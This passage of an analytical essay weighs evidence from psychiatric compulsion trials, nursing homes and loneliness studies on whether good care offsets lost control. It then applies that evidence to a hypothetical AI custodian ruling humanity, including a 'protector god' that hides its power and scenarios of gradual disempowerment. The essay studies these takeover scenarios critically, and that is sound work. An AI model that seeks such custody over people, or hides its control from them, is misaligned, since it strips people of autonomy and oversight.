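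Longer compulsion could therefore have prevented up to nine readmissions per hundred patients or caused up to 12. Burns and colleagues had planned the trial to detect a fall in readmissions from 48% to 32%, based on the earlier North Carolina trial. The confidence interval excludes an effect that large (a relative risk of 0.67), but not smaller effects that would matter to patients and hospitals. The trial would have needed about 3,000 patients, about nine times as many as it had, to narrow the interval to about 10% in either direction.

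The interval is good evidence against a large benefit for patients like these under the orders as psychiatrists used them, though it may not apply to other patients or to stricter orders. Curtis therefore went too far in arguing that the results provide no evidence about whether the orders work.

The confidence interval for readmission sets no limit on how much compulsion changes life satisfaction. Psychiatrists readmit patients because they relapse or become dangerous, not because they resent their treatment. If the orders had lowered every patient's life satisfaction by two points out of ten, or raised it by two, without affecting relapse, readmission would still have been 36% in both groups. To infer the effect on life satisfaction from the effect on readmission, we would need to know how closely the two outcomes are linked, and OCTET's readmission data don't show that.

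The trial's capability questionnaire is more relevant. Simon and colleagues calculated how far patients' scores rose above their starting level, averaged over the year. On the 100-point scale, the rise was 0.8 points larger in the group with longer compulsion, with an interval from 1 point smaller to 3 points larger. This result relies on a statistical model to fill in missing answers for most patients, so it is weaker evidence against serious harm than it looks. Among patients with complete answers, the interval runs from 3 points smaller to 6 points larger.

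A loss of 3 points over the 107 extra days of compulsion would become about 10 points over a full year. That is about one standard deviation, so even the answers about wellbeing don't rule out a large harm.

### Whether control matters less when care is good

The cases so far mostly concern one level of care at a time. To find out whether care changes the harm of losing control, we need to compare two levels. Let $D_{\text{good}}$ be the effect of losing control when care is good and $D_{\text{poor}}$ the effect when care is poor. The interaction is

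$$I = D_{\text{good}} - D_{\text{poor}}$$

In the invented example with four scores, $I$ was $-6 - (-30) = 24$. If control matters only as protection against bad care, $D_{\text{good}}$ should be close to zero and $I$ should be positive. If control also matters for its own sake, $D_{\text{good}}$ should be negative however good the care is. Some people may notice their lack of control more once they are safe and well fed, as the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs would suggest. In that case, $I$ would be negative.

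Control could still have intrinsic value even if the interaction is positive. In the example, the 6 points of harm that remain under good care could be entirely intrinsic.

The best evidence that control works as protection comes from outside institutions. Turiano, Chapman and colleagues (2014), in *Perceived Control Reduces Mortality Risk at Low, Not High, Education Levels*, followed 6,135 American adults for 14 years, during which 570 died. At the start, participants rated statements such as "What happens in my life is often beyond my control". A belief in one's own control that was one standard deviation stronger went with a 13% lower *hazard*, the risk of dying at any given time. But the association weakened as education rose, by a factor of 1.12 for each standard deviation. Together, these figures imply hazard ratios of roughly

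$$\text{less education: } \frac{0.87}{1.12} \approx 0.78 \qquad \text{more education: } 0.87 \times 1.12 \approx 0.97$$

for people one standard deviation below and above the average. Stronger beliefs went with a 22% lower hazard in the less educated group, but only 3% in the more educated one. Perhaps people with money and good health care stay alive whether or not they feel in charge, while poorer people have to rely more on their own efforts.

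That fits the protection hypothesis for survival, but education is only a rough stand-in for good conditions, and feeling in control differs from having control. Sick people may also feel less in control. When Turiano and colleagues adjusted for health and health-related behavior, the interaction shrank by about a third.

The care-budget trial allows another rough test of whether control helps only by letting people escape a failing agency. If so, older Floridians should have gained little, because nearly all of them had paid help either way. Among those who received the allowance, the estimated gain in the share very satisfied with life was about 20 percentage points, compared with about 27 for younger Arkansans, whom agencies served much worse. This hints that control has some value beyond protecting people from poor service, but the interval for older Floridians runs from about zero to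 40 points.

The paid-decision experiments, the infant monkey studies and the Norwegian prison surveys all suggest that the effect of lost control persists under good conditions, but none measured how that effect changes with the quality of care.

A recent survey of care homes comes closer, because the same residents answered questions about both autonomy and care. In *Autonomy, quality of care, life satisfaction, and depressive symptoms*, Majchrowicz, Tomaszewska and colleagues (2026) surveyed 127 residents of three Polish homes and 195 of three Slovak ones. The Slovak residents rated their care higher (4.4 out of 5, compared with 4.0). The table lists how strongly two kinds of autonomy correlated with life satisfaction.

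| | Polish homes | Slovak homes |
|---|---|---|
| Influence over one's own day | 0.23 | 0.31 |
| Taking part in decisions about care | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The correlations are stronger in the better-rated homes, the opposite of what the protection hypothesis predicts. In the Polish homes, life satisfaction was also more closely related to privacy, family contact and feeling safe than to either kind of autonomy. We would expect this if people care most about deciding for themselves once their other needs are met.

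Majchrowicz and colleagues did not test whether the correlations differed between the countries. An approximate test for influence over one's day gives

$$z = \frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.308) - \operatorname{artanh}(0.233)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{124} + \frac{1}{192}}} \approx 0.7$$

where $\operatorname{artanh}$ is a standard transformation for comparing correlations. The difference is far from significant, and the Slovak correlation would have had to reach about 0.43 to change that. The Slovak residents with more say were also more able to look after themselves, so their health may explain part of their satisfaction. The survey is therefore compatible with both hypotheses.

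Small samples are a particular problem here, because an interaction is harder to measure than an average effect. If $N$ people fall equally into the four combinations of control and care, and wellbeing has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the standard errors are

$$\text{average effect of control: } \frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{N}} \qquad \text{interaction: } \frac{4\sigma}{\sqrt{N}}$$

*The relation of psychological needs for autonomy and relatedness* (Kasser and Ryan, 1999) measured both support for autonomy and the quality of relationships, but among only 50 nursing-home residents. In a sample that small, an interaction between the two would have to exceed about 1.1 standard deviations to be statistically significant. A study would need about 2,000 residents to have an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of a quarter of a standard deviation.

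Research on parents has directly tested whether warmth changes the effects of control. Nelson, Padilla-Walker and Nielson, in *Is Hovering Smothering or Loving?*, surveyed 438 American undergraduates about "helicopter" parents, who make their grown children's decisions and solve their problems for them. Among students whose parents, especially their mothers, were not warm, those with helicopter parents had lower self-worth and took more risks. The paper's abstract reports no such association among students with warm parents, but BYU News, the university's news service, says that warmth reduced the harm without eliminating it. Both accounts could be right, since an association can be too weak to be statistically significant without being zero.

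This supports a positive interaction, at least for self-worth and risky behavior, but protection against bad care may not explain it. A student may take her mother's interference as concern if her mother is affectionate, but as a sign of her own incompetence if her mother is cold. Warmth would then make lost control less insulting without giving the student any more say over her own life.

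## How far the evidence carries over to an AI custodian

A loving mother who makes all her grown daughter's decisions resembles an AI custodian, because the daughter gets good care but has no control over her life. However, the daughter can move out, and she lives among people who make their own decisions, whereas an AI custodian might be in charge of everyone permanently.

### What the scenario involves

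In three of the futures that Conn summarizes from Max Tegmark's book, people live under an AI that holds all or most of the power. Under the "zookeeper", people "feel treated like zoo animals and lament their fate". Under the "benevolent dictator", everybody knows that an AI runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve. The "protector god" makes people happy but intervenes only in ways that preserve their feeling of control, and it hides so well that many doubt it exists.

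These descriptions assume how the subjects feel, which is what evidence would have to settle. The zookeeper and the benevolent dictator might have equal power and provide equal care, yet one has miserable subjects and the other has contented ones.

An AI might keep people this way because doing so would take so few resources. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) suggests that a sufficiently advanced AI could keep humans happy in a "zoo" or Garden of Eden with negligible resources. A forum post, *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, compares humanity to a civilization of intelligent octopuses. Most people would not want that civilization to die out if saving it were safe and took few resources, and AIs that care only a little about humans might feel the same about us.

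People could also lose power without any AI seizing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people's work and cooperation, and that people would lose influence as AI replaces that work. The paper distinguishes relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but have less and less say over the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes this account and a similar one, and points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

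Only relative disempowerment resembles custody with good care, and even then a person might still choose her home, her friends and her breakfast. She would have lost her share of *collective* control, a share that is already tiny for most people. The studies of nursing homes, wards and prisons concern *personal* control, so they provide little evidence about the effects of losing collective control alone. They are more relevant to a custodian that takes away both.

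### When a finding carries over

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers can use a result from one population to predict an effect in another. They call such a result *transportable*. In their first example, researchers run a trial in Los Angeles and want to predict the treatment's effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the researchers can average the age-specific effects using New York's mix of ages. The same method for the effect of losing control gives

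$$D_{\text{new}} = \sum_g D_g \times q_g$$

where $D_g$ is the effect that studies found in group $g$, and $q_g$ is that group's share of the new population.

Suppose that losing control lowers wellbeing by 4 points among frail people and by 10 points among healthy ones, and that 80% of the people in a study were frail. In the new population, only 20% are. The two averages are

$$\text{study: } 0.8(-4) + 0.2(-10) = -5.2 \qquad \text{new population: } 0.2(-4) + 0.8(-10) = -8.8$$

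The study's own average would understate the harm, but reweighting corrects it.

If everyone in the study had been frail, the effect on healthy people would be an unknown number $h$, and the prediction would be $0.2(-4) + 0.8h$. On a scale from 0 to 100 where free, healthy people average 80, $h$ could be anything from −80 to +20, so the prediction could be anything from −64.8 to +15.2. Adding more frail participants would not narrow that range; only an assumption about healthy people could. For example, if healthy people lose at least as many points as frail ones, the average effect is a loss of at least 4 points.

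Custody changes the care people get, so care can't be adjusted for in the same way as age. In the first worked example, people without control scored 74 under good care and 30 under poor care. Suppose that 60% of people had good care before custody and that the custodian provides it to everyone. Weighting the scores by earlier care would predict an average of 56.4, but the correct average is 74. Pearl and Bareinboim show that the weights must reflect the care people would have in the new setting. This works only if care of a given quality does people as much good from an AI as from human staff, and if no hidden factor, such as frailty, affects both care and wellbeing.

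Pearl and Bareinboim decide what can carry over from one setting to another by drawing a diagram of causes and marking each variable that might work differently in the second setting. If every variable is marked, nothing carries over. For an AI custodian, wellbeing needs a mark, because people may react differently to the same food, company and locked door if they know the door will never open.

### Neglect, selection and stigma

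A competent AI custodian would not neglect or abuse anyone, so comparisons between bad institutions and ordinary homes overstate the harm it would do. It would also house everyone, whereas detention in Pittsburgh may have caused some patients to lose their homes. However, the direct effect of lost control could be larger or smaller without neglect.

If an AI had custody of everyone, selection could no longer make custody look worse than it is. But most of them would be healthy adults, whom the studies of custody barely include. The healthy adults in this literature are mainly the students in the paid-decision experiments, which did not measure wellbeing.

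The existing studies probably understate the direct harm to healthy adults. A woman who can drive, work and raise children has more control to lose than one who needs help to get out of bed. Confinement also gave some prisoners treatment and kept them away from drugs, which may have offset what they lost. Most healthy adults don't need those benefits. However, healthy people may be better at finding new interests, which could reduce the harm.

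People who are poor, ill or in danger might be better off under a custodian than they are now, even if losing control harmed them.

Individual stigma would mostly disappear, because a landlord cannot look down on a former patient if the same AI has custody of both. Studies of people who left psychiatric wards therefore overstate this part of the harm for the AI case. Scanlon's point about standing also depends on what people generally expect adults to decide. If no adult decides anything important, being refused a choice doesn't mark a person as less competent than the neighbors.

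People might instead feel a shared loss of standing. *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents* (2025) compares a superintelligent AI's relation to humans with humans' relation to animals, and counts "domesticating" humans, for instance by restricting their autonomy, as an ethical risk. People have lived with unbeatable chess computers for decades without much shame, but those computers have no control over their lives. None of the cases includes a loss of standing that everyone shares, so if such a loss is harmful, the cases understate the harm of living under an AI custodian.

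### Permanence, appeal and the world outside

Most people in the studies could expect their custody to end, often within weeks or months. Many nursing-home residents stay until they die, but the experiments there varied how much choice residents had over small matters, not whether they could expect to leave. So no study compared permanent custody with temporary custody under the same conditions.

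The studies probably understate the harm because they leave out permanence, and an effect too small to detect after a few extra months of compulsion could add up over 50 years. But they could also overstate it, since some people may accept a situation they cannot change more easily than one that might end next month.

People in the studies also had someone to appeal to, such as a tribunal or the manager of a nursing home. Being unable to appeal may be distressing in itself, which is another reason to think the studies understate the harm. Without a way to appeal, good care is also less certain. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions serve people partly because they need them, a custodian that needs nobody would lack that incentive to keep caring for people.

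The invented scores show how much this matters. Losing control cost 6 points under good care and 30 under poor care. If care has a probability $p$ of turning bad, whether or not people have control, the expected effect of losing control is

$$-6(1-p) - 30p = -6 - 24p$$

A one-in-four chance of bad care doubles the expected loss from 6 points to 12. People would also suffer from the bad care itself. Assuming that an AI will always be attentive therefore leaves out most of the instrumental value of control.

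The lack of a free society outside could both reduce and add to the harm. A prisoner can see on television what he is missing, whereas a custodian's wards would have no free contemporaries to envy. In that respect the prison studies overstate the harm. But the wards would also have no visitors, lawyers or journalists from outside, and nowhere to escape to.

After a generation or two in an AI's custody, nobody would remember being free. The infant monkeys that never controlled their treats were more fearful than those that did, which suggests that growing up without control may harm even people who never had it to lose. People born into custody might not recognize that harm, and might report being perfectly content.

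### Comfort from a machine

Good care also means attention, and current AI is good at producing comforting words. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) asked 556 people to compare written replies to short accounts of personal experiences. Participants rated AI replies as more compassionate than those by trained crisis-line volunteers, even when they knew which replies came from AI. However, they were judging replies to other people and did not need comfort themselves.

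In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) put participants in the position of the person receiving the reply. In three of their four studies, people imagined themselves in situations such as arriving at their parents' house to find that their father had died. They then chose a reply from a human or an AI, both truthfully labelled. They chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, but rated the AI's replies higher. The AI's lead was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants had written the human replies, but only about 0.2 points when the human replies had been selected for quality.

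*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants, in which an AI wrote every reply but the researchers attributed some to humans. Participants found the replies more supportive, and felt better after reading them, if they thought a human had written them. Part of the comfort therefore comes from believing that somebody cares. A custodian that ruled openly could not supply that belief unless people came to think that it really cared. A protector god could hide that its replies came from an AI, but this might not fully work, because participants who suspected that an AI had helped with a "human" reply felt less supported.

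### Loneliness

Kind words from an AI may not build a relationship. UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a randomized study of 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, each student texted an unfamiliar fellow student, chatted with an AI designed to be an ideal supportive friend, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry. Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a person and by about 2% among those who used the chatbot, which was no better than the journal, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. The chatbot eased bad moods and expressed more empathy than the human partners. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suspects that the students who used it missed being able to give support back.

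*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) questions this comparison because the students who texted each other had met briefly beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. The review also cites experiments in which an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as a human stranger did, at least for a while.

A larger trial makes the lack of memory a less likely explanation. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers altered the model's internal activity to make it more or less eager for a relationship, and gave some versions access to past conversations. Memory had no detectable effect on people's emotional or social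 health. Neither did the AI's eagerness, and the confidence interval for social health rules out a benefit above 0.10 standard deviations. People grew sadder each week about conversations ending, but felt less and less understood.

The trial mainly compares one style of AI with another, so it cannot show how much good or harm talking to an AI does overall. It also used a much smaller model than the leading ones. Evidence on older people, who are more like the residents of institutions, is too limited to help. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pools three trials with 190 participants. The estimated fall in loneliness is 0.67 standard deviations, but the interval runs from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23.

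Some research links longer chatbot use to more loneliness. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) studied this over several weeks, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) points out that the earlier study had no comparison group without a chatbot. The link may exist because lonely people talk to chatbots for longer.

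In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by taking AI away. They randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to go without AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, whose members also saw more people in person. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have got from an AI.

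Two weeks after the experiment, the same group scored 0.18 standard deviations higher on feelings of autonomy, though its general wellbeing was no better. The difference in autonomy may be due to differences in who answered the follow-up survey, since about 76% of the two-week group responded, compared with 66% of the one-day group.

The experiment suggests that an AI can crowd out human company just by being useful, and a custodian would be useful for everything. But it could leave families and neighbors together to keep each other company, without having to be anyone's friend itself. If Li is right that people need to give support as well as receive it, they also need something to give. A woman cannot cook for a sick friend if the custodian has already fed him and does not let her into the kitchen. Good care might then require giving people back some control.

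### Responsibility in a team of AIs

A custodian might consist of many AI agents, each with its own task. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested whether models that behave well alone also behave well together. In one task, either a single agent or a team of one manager and eight programmers built software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. It was impossible to do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people. Treating 27 people at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how many lives to risk to save money.

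With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models tested, the teams' software caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software did. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, to notice that it was missing patients and to try to fix it. Across all five models, the average gap was 24 points, and it shrank to 4 after the researchers accounted for these three behaviors. As in other mediation analyses, the researchers had not randomly assigned the behaviors. The AI that labeled them also had access to each program's results, which may have influenced its labels.

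The size of the gap was hard to predict. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the Mythos Preview teams did only 3 points worse than a single agent. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole system and give every agent a written safety specification. Similarly, care in the British children's homes of the 1960s was less rigid where the head of a unit could make everyday decisions.

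An AI custodian could have excellent agents for meals, housing and medicine, and none that checked whether anyone was happy. In a human institution, residents whose needs no department covers can complain until somebody notices. It seems good design could correct such gaps in an AI custodian, but if its residents have no power to make anyone listen, the designers have to do this in advance.

### Would good care be enough?

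The case for optimism rests on three findings. Better care greatly helped children who remained in custody, control over visits brought adults no detectable extra benefit, and months of extra compulsion did adults no measurable harm. An AI custodian could provide good care, predictable plans and considerate treatment together. The remaining harm might then be like the frustration Norwegian prisoners feel, and perhaps milder, since nobody would be there as a punishment.

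The argument against applying these results to an AI custodian is that those adults still controlled most of their lives, so the results do not predict the effect of losing nearly every choice. No study has examined healthy adults in permanent custody with no appeal and no free society outside, so reweighting the existing data cannot produce an estimate for that condition.

The optimistic case is fairly strong for survival and physical health, provided that the care stays good, but much weaker for adults' happiness. Although bad institutions make custody look worse than it would be under a competent custodian, most of the other differences between institutions and an AI custodian suggest more harm than the studies of good care found. A small effect in those studies is therefore more likely to underestimate the harm of life under a custodian than to overestimate it.

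### Worth that wellbeing does not measure

Some people would object to a custodian even if it made everyone happy. *When Autonomy Breaks* (2025) argues that no reward can adequately compensate for lost autonomy, because if happiness could, there would be no reason to free a contented slave. Kulveit and colleagues regard relative disempowerment as an enormous loss of human potential, even if quality of life stays at least as high as it is today.

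No study of wellbeing can confirm or refute these views, because they concern what matters besides wellbeing. The protector god is the hardest case, because its subjects feel in control and might answer every questionnaire in this literature just as free people would. Anyone who thinks these subjects have still lost something must value autonomy for reasons other than how it makes people feel.
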